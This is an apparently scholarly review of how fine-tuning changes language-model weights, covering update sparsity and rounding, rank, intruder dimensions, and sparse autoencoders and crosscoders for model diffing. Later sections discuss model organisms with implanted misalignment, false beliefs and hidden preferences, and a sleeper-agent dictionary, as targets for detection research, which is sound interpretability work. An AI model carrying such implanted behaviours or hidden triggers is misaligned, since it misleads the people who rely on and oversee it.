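The measured share of weights that fine-tuning changes depends on what counts as a change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and ignored differences of up to 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 reinforcement learning updates. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the layer-normalisation weights barely changed.

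Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork. To test whether training only this subnetwork was enough, they went back to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. With one reinforcement learning method, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training, and 90.5% of all weights ended up at the same values as in ordinary training. With DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 94% of the weights matched. All the weights matched when the researchers raised the tolerance to 0.0001, but this is a loose test because many of the changes made by training may be smaller than that.

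Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the DPO training with a different random seed. Each run's subnetwork contained about 60% of the other's, compared with 37% by chance. In a harder test, they compared two runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm. One subnetwork contained 59% of the other (23% by chance), which in turn contained 33% of the first (13% by chance). They take this overlap as a sign that the pretrained model has a partly transferable structure. If reinforcement learning did adjust the same existing module each time, that would be good evidence for reuse.

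### Rounding hides most of the changes

Bfloat16 has 7 bits for the digits of a number, so it can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near a weight of 0.02, the stored values lie about 0.00012 apart. Training software usually updates a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, while the model runs on a rounded version.

Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly that much at each update. A weight midway between two rounding boundaries is about 0.00006 from either one, so it needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. If the steps go up and down at random, it typically needs about 20², or 400. At ten times the learning rate, two or three steps in one direction would be enough. Smaller weights also need fewer steps. Near 0.0005, stored values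 are only 0.000004 apart, so a single step can be enough.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect. At each update, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. They estimate that a typical update is too small to change the rounded value of a weight larger than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models they examined were larger than that.

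Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and compared how many weights kept the same value from one update to the next in different number formats.

| Format | Unchanged per update (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.54 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 97.57 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 99.39 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 99.93 |

FP16 has 10 bits for the digits, so fewer changes are lost to rounding than in bfloat16. These figures describe single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after a whole run. But if nearly every 32-bit weight changes at every update, nearly all will also differ from their starting values at the end of the run. Miahi and Belilovsky cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which training entirely in 32 bits removed the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights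 in one run as untouched throughout training, which can be true only of the rounded values.

The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 causes a further problem. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 has more than a hundred values in between. Zhu and colleagues therefore scale the tolerance to the size of the weights. They count two stored weights *w* and *w*′ as equal only if

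|*w*′ − *w*| ≤ 0.001 × max(|*w*|, |*w*′|)

Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than the test's tolerance, so the test effectively checks whether the stored bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The lower figures for reinforcement learning may partly reflect the choice of models, since Zhu and colleagues examined newer ones. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

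Rounding also makes the frozen-weight experiment less surprising. If the model runs in bfloat16, a change too small to alter a weight's stored value has no effect on the output. The stored models before and after training therefore differ only in the changed weights, so those weights must be sufficient for the new behaviour. It is more surprising that training them alone leads to nearly the same values as training the full model.

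### What remains of the difference

Reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the better measurement. The cleanest comparison uses two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained by each method from the same base model, with similar performance on mathematics. Reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the stored weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% unchanged.

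The sparsity of weight changes may depend more on the source of the training text than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found high sparsity when a model trained on answers it might well have written itself, and low sparsity when the answers came from elsewhere.

| Starting model | Training | Text close to the model's own? | Unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | supervised, on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2 |
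| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same, in repeated rounds | yes | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, after supervised training on similar data | yes | 81.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO, without that preparation | no | 7.7 |

This makes sense, because a model that already gives an answer high probability needs little adjustment to produce it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, the more obvious explanation, hardly mattered. In one comparison, sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. However, some rows in the table come from public models with different training recipes, and Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main influence on sparsity. To separate the effect of the text from that of the training recipe, someone would have to train on both kinds of text at the same learning rate for the same number of updates.

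Sparsity changes with training length as well. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it fall during one run and level off near 80%, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that it falls as reinforcement learning continues.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. The 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, and a run of several hundred updates has far more than the 20 steps needed to change a rounded weight of ordinary size. If such a weight looks unchanged at the end, its steps must have largely cancelled out or been much smaller than usual. They propose that each reinforcement learning update can change the model's output only a little, and that the structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update away from the directions in which the matrices act most strongly. In their measurements, reinforcement learning barely altered the largest singular values of the weight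 matrices, which measure how strongly the matrices act in these directions, while supervised fine-tuning altered them much more. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less, because it doesn't depend on counting rounded weights.

The claim that the same subnetworks recur also holds in a weaker form. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the changed weights in pairs of runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. Hu and colleagues found repetition within a single run, where by the tenth update, 72% to 77% of the changed positions in most weight matrices had changed at least once before. The earlier updates together had changed at most about 7% of the weights, so chance would give a far lower figure.

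Part of the explanation is that small weights cross rounding boundaries easily, and all runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues confirm that the changed positions contain more small weights than expected by chance.

In another experiment, they applied the cancelling rotations to selected layers before training, which left the model's function unchanged. In those layers, the overlap with the positions changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it remained high elsewhere. They conclude that the pretrained weights determine where the changes appear. The result is almost inevitable, since rotating a matrix scrambles any pattern of positions, whether it reflects a working module or just the sizes of the weights. A list of changed positions therefore can't identify a working module, though reinforcement learning may still reuse one.

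### Rank and the number of directions

Every matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along *v*, multiplies it by the singular value σ and writes the result along *u*. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero σ.

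When Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of weight differences from reinforcement learning, the average was above 99% of the maximum. They conclude that the changes are sparse but span nearly all the directions available. However, they measured rank by counting nonzero singular values, and that count is easy to inflate. If training makes a change of rank 1 and the software then rounds every weight, the difference between the stored matrices will usually have a much higher rank, because rounding errors have no common pattern.

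The number of pieces the new behaviour needs is a more useful measure. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions for them. The experiment kept the largest 1% of the pieces of each weight difference, which would be 41 out of 4,096, and scaled them up to match the norm of the full difference. The resulting model had 120% of the original gain on one set of competition problems and 115% on another. The same procedure substantially worsened a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

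The scaling makes both results harder to interpret. It enlarges the remaining pieces, which may be why the reduced models beat the fully trained ones. If the largest 1% of a supervised update held only a tenth of its squared norm, the procedure would multiply those pieces by about 3.2, and the damage could come from that increase rather than from the missing pieces.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests a more extreme version, keeping only the largest piece for each matrix. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same construction and cites an earlier finding that such a model reasons about as well as the fully trained one. So a weight difference can have almost full rank while nearly all of its useful effect comes from a few directions.

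The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions is older than these experiments. In 2021, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer found that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that training a small number of values is enough to achieve 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This finding helped to motivate LoRA. In 2023, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues worked on skill localization, searching a fine-tuned model for a small set of weights responsible for its performance on a particular task.

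As with steering vectors, the success of a small change doesn't show that the model already had the behaviour. Low rank is also a weaker restriction than it sounds. A rank-1 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 free parameters, which hold about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic with a total of 208 bits across the whole network. A rank-1 change can also connect any input direction to any output direction, so it could strengthen an existing link or make a new one.

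### Intruder dimensions

The studies above decompose the weight difference. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) instead decompose the complete weight matrix before and after fine-tuning to check whether its main directions are the same. They compute the cosine similarity between each of the fine-tuned matrix's ten leading output directions and every output direction of the starting matrix. They call a direction an intruder dimension if its best match falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

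In Llama-2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. In RoBERTa, a smaller language model, LoRA consistently produced them at ranks up to 16. Intruder dimensions became rarer at high ranks, and a rank-2,048 Llama adapter with the usual scaling had none.

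An intruder dimension is not necessarily a new feature. It can be a mixture of the old directions, and an equal mixture of 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. There is also no reason to expect the model's features to line up with these directions. The direction for reckless advice might be a mixture of hundreds of them, and if LoRA strengthened it enough, it would count as an intruder even though the model already had the feature.

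Shuttleworth and colleagues also studied how intruders affect the forgetting of abilities learned in pretraining. Across a set of RoBERTa runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the model's loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

Reducing the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix tests whether intruders cause forgetting. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking neighbouring directions from the starting model made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore contribute to forgetting, and the new skill doesn't need them at full strength. This suggests that the most conspicuous new direction in the weights may not be the mechanism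 behind the new behaviour. Even so, models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, except at high learning rates or after training on several tasks in a row.

### When LoRA produces intruders

In July 2026, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a rule for when intruders appear. They treat the adapter's largest singular value, after the usual LoRA scaling, as its strength. For a square matrix, an intruder should appear when this strength exceeds

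θ = 1/φ(*z*), where φ(*z*) is the average of *z* / (*z*² − σᵢ²) over all singular values σᵢ of the starting matrix

and *z* is slightly larger than the largest of them. If the other singular values are small, the threshold is close to the largest one. If many of them are nearly as large, φ increases and the threshold falls. The derivation assumes that the adapter's direction has no special relationship to those of the starting matrix.

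Xie and Alanwar tested the rule on 18 adapters by scaling each one up and down and recording the strength at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Using the adapter's median threshold for every matrix did about as well, at 83%, but the median is known only after the scans, while the rule needs just the starting weights and the adapter. Given one matrix with intruders and one without, the rule ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. Intruders tended to appear at lower strengths than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

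The rule explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. With the same data and number of updates as LoRA, full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 385 directions in a Qwen model and 345 in a Llama model. The strongest part of the change outside the starting matrix's leading directions was 100 to 200 times smaller than the threshold. LoRA has to fit its change into fewer directions, so the change in each direction is stronger.

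Synthetic updates support this explanation. Updates concentrated in a random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength, while equally large updates along the matrix's leading directions never produced any. The test can therefore distinguish strengthening a matrix's leading direction from adding a strong mixture of directions, but it can't show whether that mixture is a feature the model already had.

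Intruders also depend heavily on the model and the training settings. After LoRA training on mathematics at rank 256, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, while none in OLMo-2-7B did. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's figure to 27% and slightly raised its accuracy on school-level problems. It is unlikely that learning mathematics required new machinery in nine tenths of Mistral's matrices but none of OLMo-2's, or that a lower learning rate removed most of that requirement.

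The threshold is more useful for predicting damage. Across 16 adapters, an adapter's median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which the model's predictions of ordinary text began to deteriorate. In Mistral, strengthening only the matrices predicted to be above the threshold ruined the model, while an update of the same total norm in the other matrices did far less harm. In Qwen and Llama, the harm differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

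Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to using cosine similarity between singular vectors. Reordering a layer's hidden neurons, with matching changes to the next layer, leaves the model's function intact but can change the similarities. They propose comparing each new direction with the whole space spanned by the starting matrix's main directions, so that a mixture of those directions isn't counted as new. But reordering the neurons can also move that space, so the proposal doesn't fully resolve their objection. The objection matters little for a short fine-tune, because it is unlikely to reorder the neurons.

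### Comparing singular vectors in the wrong order

*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that full fine-tuning keeps the main directions. Si and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 170,000 commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. The leading singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to those of the starting model, while the lower ones remained similar. Si and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates new, task-specific directions.

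They compared the first vector of one model with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. But a vector's index only records the order of the singular values, which can change even when the vectors don't. Suppose a matrix has the directions *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and fine-tuning adds a stronger direction *n* at right angles to them all.

| Index | Starting model (singular value) | Fine-tuned model (singular value) | Cosine at the same index |
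|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* (10) | *n* (12) | 0 |
| 2 | *q* (9) | *p* (10) | 0 |
| 3 | *r* (8) | *q* (9) | 0 |
| 4 | *s* (7) | *r* (8) | 0 |

All four similarities are zero, although *p*, *q* and *r* are unchanged. Searching for each direction's best match, as Shuttleworth and colleagues do, would find one new direction and three old ones. They show this kind of shift in models trained with LoRA, where the intruders move the old directions down the list.

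Swaps among the leading vectors probably explain the result from Si and colleagues better than an added direction, which would also have misaligned the lower vectors. If fine-tuning increases the largest singular values by different amounts, their order can change. The growth that Si and colleagues observed would then produce the low similarities, and the change would be closer to reweighting existing directions than to creating new ones.

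Near-ties between singular values cause a similar problem. If two singular values are 10 and 9.9, adding 0.1 to each of the two off-diagonal entries changes the matrix by only 1% of its norm but rotates both singular vectors by about 32 degrees, though they still span the same plane. Xie and Alanwar found that in every matrix they scanned from real models, the gaps between leading singular values were too small for a standard mathematical guarantee against such rotations to apply. A real reorientation is still possible, because Si and colleagues used a different model and dataset from Shuttleworth and colleagues. Comparing the whole space spanned by the leading vectors, or searching for the best match to each vector, would help show whether one occurred.

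### Narrow fine-tunes with LoRA

Researchers who study implanted behaviours usually work with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. Most narrow model organisms come from supervised training with LoRA, often on text that another model wrote. The sparsity results for reinforcement learning are weak evidence about these models, because their training text may be very different from anything the starting model would write, and LoRA typically uses a much higher learning rate. Xie and Alanwar used 0.0002, about 70 times the rate in the rounding example.

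For a LoRA model, the sparsity figure depends on how the model is saved. Haseeb and Tahir's financial-advice model has an update sparsity of 100% as long as the adapter is kept separate. Merging the adapter into the original weights would barely change the model's behavior, but it could change nearly every entry in the adapted matrices, except where rounding hides the difference.

The low rank of its weight difference is no more informative, because Haseeb and Tahir capped the rank of each matrix's change at 32. Full fine-tuning on the same advice might spread the change over hundreds of directions, as it did in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. An intruder dimension in a rank-limited model could likewise result from forcing the change into a few strong directions.

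Rank is informative when training uses much less of it than the method allows. Wang, Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that a rank-64 adapter acted along essentially one direction. Even then, the weights alone don't show whether the starting model already used that direction. To find out, a researcher has to connect the weight change to the model's activations, for example by removing a known persona direction from the gradients during training and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

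## Whether feature dictionaries can tell new features from reused ones

To connect a weight change to a model's features, a researcher needs a list of those features. Nobody can write such a list by hand for a large model, so researchers train a second, simpler network to produce the list, which is called a dictionary. Comparing the starting model's dictionary with the fine-tuned model's would be enough to find new features if both were complete and accurate, but the way a dictionary is trained affects what it contains, and the common methods err in different directions.

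### Dictionaries built from the starting model

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *x*, computes a strength *f*ⱼ for each entry *j* in its dictionary, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

*f*ⱼ = max(0, *e*ⱼ · *x* + *c*ⱼ)

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

The encoder direction *e*ⱼ determines when an entry is active, and the decoder direction *d*ⱼ is what the entry contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises

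|*x* − *x̂*|² + α(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term, the L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero. The list of strengths for one activation is its code.

A dictionary trained only on the starting model has no entry for a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses. Part of such a direction ends up in the reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, and the rest activates old entries whose encoder directions overlap with it. The active entries are therefore always old features, even if fine-tuning created new ones. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by training their dictionary further on the sleeper agent.

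A large reconstruction error suggests that the old dictionary no longer fits. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026) trained a dictionary on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and applied it to a version fine-tuned to classify images. The unexplained variance rose from 22% to 128%, which is worse than predicting the average activation every time. Only 19% of the original features were still active. A similarity measure that ignores rotations fell from 1 to 0.40, so fine-tuning had done more than rotate the whole representation.

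Morelli and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on any change the old dictionary couldn't express:

|Δ*x* − (Δ*f*₁*d*₁ + Δ*f*₂*d*₂ + …)|²

Here Δ*x* is the activation difference and Δ*f*ⱼ is the change in entry *j*'s strength. They also penalised activating entries that had been inactive on the same image. The resulting model classified images about as well as, or better than, models trained with leading methods for robust fine-tuning. So the task didn't require new directions outside the old dictionary, even though ordinary fine-tuning produced them.

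### Similar activations with different codes

A change in the code can be difficult to interpret, as a study of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, shows. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) fine-tuned the model separately on four tasks and ran the starting and fine-tuned versions on the same held-out text. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the two versions at layer 22 of 26, both for the raw activations and for their codes in a 262,144-entry dictionary trained on the starting model.

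| Task | Training examples | Raw activations | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap was smaller in earlier layers. At layer 7, the similarities after training on MultiNLI were 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the codes. (The paper's introduction gives different code similarities for MultiNLI, including 0.509 at layer 22.) Chopra concludes that the meaning changes greatly even though the activations stay stable.

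However, the code similarity could fall this far without any new features. These dictionaries set entries below a threshold to zero and leave those above it unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 1.00 for every entry, and ten entries are at 1.05 and five more at 0.95. If fine-tuning lowers five of the ten by 0.1 and raises the five at 0.95 by 0.1, then five of the ten active entries become zero and five new entries become active.

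| Entries | Strength in starting model | Strength in fine-tuned model | Code in starting model | Code in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unchanged | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Five lowered | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Five raised | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

Each code has ten active entries, and the two codes share five, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Before the threshold is applied, the similarity of the strengths is 0.997. All the entries existed in the starting model, and none changed by more than about a tenth.

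The raw similarity also makes the change look smaller than it is. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.960, their difference is 28% as long as each vector. Activations also often share a large constant part, which raises the similarity between any two of them. If this part accounts for 90% of the squared length, a similarity of just 0.6 in the remainder gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. These dictionaries subtract a constant before they compute the code, so part of the gap could arise even without a threshold.

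The fall to 0.557 could therefore come from pure reweighting or from a new feature, which would activate a scattering of old entries. A useful baseline would be to add random noise of the same size as the activation difference to the starting model's activations and measure how far the code similarity falls.

Chopra also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, disrupted three times as many features in layer 7 as in layer 22 (30 versus 10), and suggests that safety training works on earlier layers. But the analysis lists the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

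### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that can have entries for either model. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and computes a single strength *f*ⱼ for each entry. Each entry has two decoder directions, *s*ⱼ for the starting model and *t*ⱼ for the fine-tuned one:

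*x̂*(starting) = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*ₛ

*x̂*(fine-tuned) = *f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ + … + *b*ₜ

If an entry helps to reconstruct only one model, its direction for the other model should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

*r*ⱼ = |*t*ⱼ| / (|*s*ⱼ| + |*t*ⱼ|)

A value near 1 suggests a feature found only in the fine-tuned model, a value near 0 suggests one found only in the starting model, and 0.5 suggests one shared by both models. The measure ignores direction, so an entry can score 0.5 even if *s*ⱼ and *t*ⱼ are at right angles.

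The features that seemed to be exclusive to one model soon looked suspicious. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that they tended to be active on a large share of the text and to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of the problem to the L1 penalty. In a crosscoder, the penalty for each entry is

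*f*ⱼ(|*s*ⱼ| + |*t*ⱼ|)

This penalty can make shared features look new in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the starting model's activations and one of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's, and that the strength is 1 whenever the feature is present. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the crosscoder chooses the lengths that minimise

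(0.4 − |*s*|)² + |*s*| and (1 − |*t*|)² + |*t*|

The best values are |*s*| = 0 and |*t*| = 0.5, because any increase in |*s*| raises the penalty more than it reduces the error. The relative norm is then 1, even though fine-tuning only made an existing feature 2.5 times as strong. The starting model's share of the feature becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other artifact is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary entry), in which a concept that both models have can appear as one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. This can happen because the loss does not favor a shared entry over two exclusive ones. If both models represent a concept with equal strength on the same tokens, one shared entry with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two exclusive entries, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2. Minder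 and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions.

To detect these artifacts, they took entries that seemed to belong only to the fine-tuned model and checked how well they explained the starting model's activations. For each model, they found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ |β*f*ⱼ(*x*)*t*ⱼ − *h*(*x*)|²

where *h*(*x*) is that model's activation on text *x*, and the sum runs over many texts. They then divided the starting model's β by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means that the entry really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They applied the same test separately to the reconstructions, which reveal decoupling, and to the errors, which reveal shrinkage.

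In a comparison of the raw and chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed at least one of these tests. When a crosscoder enforced sparsity with BatchTopK instead, most of its chat-only entries passed. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the most active entries in each batch of text and doesn't penalize their length. Splitting a concept into a pair of exclusive entries also takes up two of those places instead of the one that a shared entry would use. Many of the chat-only entries from this crosscoder were easy to interpret. Some were active when the user stated something false or asked the model about its own feelings, and others were active on different kinds of requests that the model refuses.

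Minder and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect behaviour. They added chat entries to the raw model's activations in a middle layer, then ran the remaining layers of the chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 entries with the highest relative norms into a higher and a lower half. At the start of a response, adding the higher half removed 50% of the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's, while adding the lower half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative norm did not predict a larger effect. Both dictionaries missed a good deal, since over full responses, copying the chat model's reconstruction error into the raw model reduced the difference slightly more than copying everything in the dictionary.

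BatchTopK removes artifacts of the penalty, but it does not show that a chat-only feature is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different text. For example, the raw model may have a direction that is active on written refusals. If chat training makes this direction active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, only the chat model will use it at that token, and the crosscoder may create a chat-only entry for it even though the change is rewiring. This is a realistic concern because 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on the markers of the chat format. Searching the raw model for the same direction on ordinary text would help rule out rewiring.

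### Small changes that joint training misses

Narrow fine-tuning causes the opposite problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries per token, so training favours the entries that reduce the error most. If a shared feature has length 1 in both models, describing it removes a squared error of 2 on every token where it is active. If fine-tuning adds a component of length 0.3, describing it removes only 0.09, and perhaps only on one token in a hundred. Training will nearly always favour the shared feature, even if the small component controls the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

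In March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, proposed training the dictionary directly on the difference between the models. They reserve 80% of the entries for differences and add a delta loss to the usual reconstruction error:

|Δ*x* − Σ *f*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ)|²

The sum includes only the reserved entries, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. Whatever the two models share cancels out of Δ*x*, so it no longer obscures a small change. To make the change more visible, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 random prompts, then ran both models on all the answers.

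They tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from training on bad financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they examined the three reserved entries with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if steering with an entry changed behaviour as expected and the text that most strongly activated it matched the fine-tuning.

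Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. An older crosscoder that reserves entries for shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active entries succeeded on four. The paper's figures for a budget of 200 are inconsistent, since it names five organisms in one place and counts four in another. Delta-Crosscoder's lead is still large enough to suggest that ordinary joint training misses important changes. Failing to find a new feature with an ordinary crosscoder is therefore weak evidence of reuse.

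To test whether the method finds differences where none exist, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the reserved entries all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the entries passed the tests of behaviour. The method therefore raised no false alarm on identical models, but this is an easy test because Δ*x* is exactly zero on every text, so the delta loss pushes *s*ⱼ and *t*ⱼ together. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned briefly on varied, harmless text, which would differ slightly from the original but have no narrow behaviour to find.

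The relative norm also doesn't show that the successful entries are new. In one set of runs without the fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and describe it as comparable to the values in ordinary runs. A relative norm of 0.525 is only slightly outside the range for identical models and far from 1. The relative norm can help to choose candidates, but these entries would count as shared by the usual standard.

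The number of features found also depends on the size of the dictionary. With about 114,000 entries, the method found around six related features where it had found one or two with about 18,000, so the number of features does not show how many separate changes occurred in the model.

### Steering the starting model

Kassem and colleagues then added the directions they had found to the starting models. They reason that if a direction produces the fine-tuned behaviour there, the starting model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues used the same kind of test for backtracking.

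The results varied with the type of fine-tune. The main direction from the misaligned models made the starting models give misaligned answers. The direction from a model trained on false baking advice made its starting model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The direction for the cat preference did not produce a clear preference for cats. It made the starting model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, on open-ended prompts, and express affection for cats, dogs and elephants when asked for its favourite animal.

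The baking result shows why success in this test is weak evidence that the behaviour was already in the starting model. That model rejected the claim when asked, and fine-tuning taught it the claim through thousands of synthetic documents. The dictionary learned the direction partly from the fine-tuned model's activations, and the words that activated it most strongly included "cake", "temperature" and "450". The direction could be a mixture of old directions for these ideas and for agreement. Adding it supplies the content of the claim from outside, much as a sentence in the prompt would, so the starting model could repeat the claim without having already believed it.

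Like other steering experiments, this one shows only that the starting model's later layers can respond to the direction. Fine-tuning may still have built the connection that activates the direction when someone asks about baking. One control would be to ask the steered model about a different false temperature. If it agreed with that too, the vector would mostly encode agreement, or the topic of ovens, rather than the specific claim.

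The case for reuse is stronger for misalignment. The direction from models trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful ones rather than medical advice. The training topic alone can't explain this, so the direction seems to have triggered something broader that the starting model could already express. This fits OpenAI's account of persona features in GPT-4o. But the direction from models trained on risky financial advice mostly produced speculative financial proposals, so it probably also encoded some of the training topic.

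The failure with cats is weak evidence of rewiring. The starting model may lack a link from the animal feature to this particular preference, but the method may instead have found an imprecise direction. Steering was also weak and inconsistent in the fine-tuned model when the prompt didn't ask about preferences, and the dictionary was poor. About 64% of its entries were never active over a long stretch of training, compared with 8% in the BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 200. In the backtracking experiment, the vector that failed in the starting model worked well in the fine-tuned model, which makes that failure much more informative.

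### Supervised reasoning training

Crosscoder studies of reasoning models, which involve longer and broader training, have reached conflicting answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that supervised training on written reasoning repurposes features shared by the starting and fine-tuned models and suppresses features found only in the starting model. The model did not learn to reason when the shared features were kept from changing during training, but its reasoning still improved when the features found only in the starting model were protected. The suppression therefore seems to be a side effect, while the improvement depends on the shared features. Steering the starting model with features selected for reasoning raised its performance slightly, by 3.46%, without further training.

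*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* also used a crosscoder and found that models trained on another model's reasoning had significantly different directions for features such as self-correction. A different direction may mean a new feature, but it could also mean an old feature that has rotated or that the dictionary has split differently.

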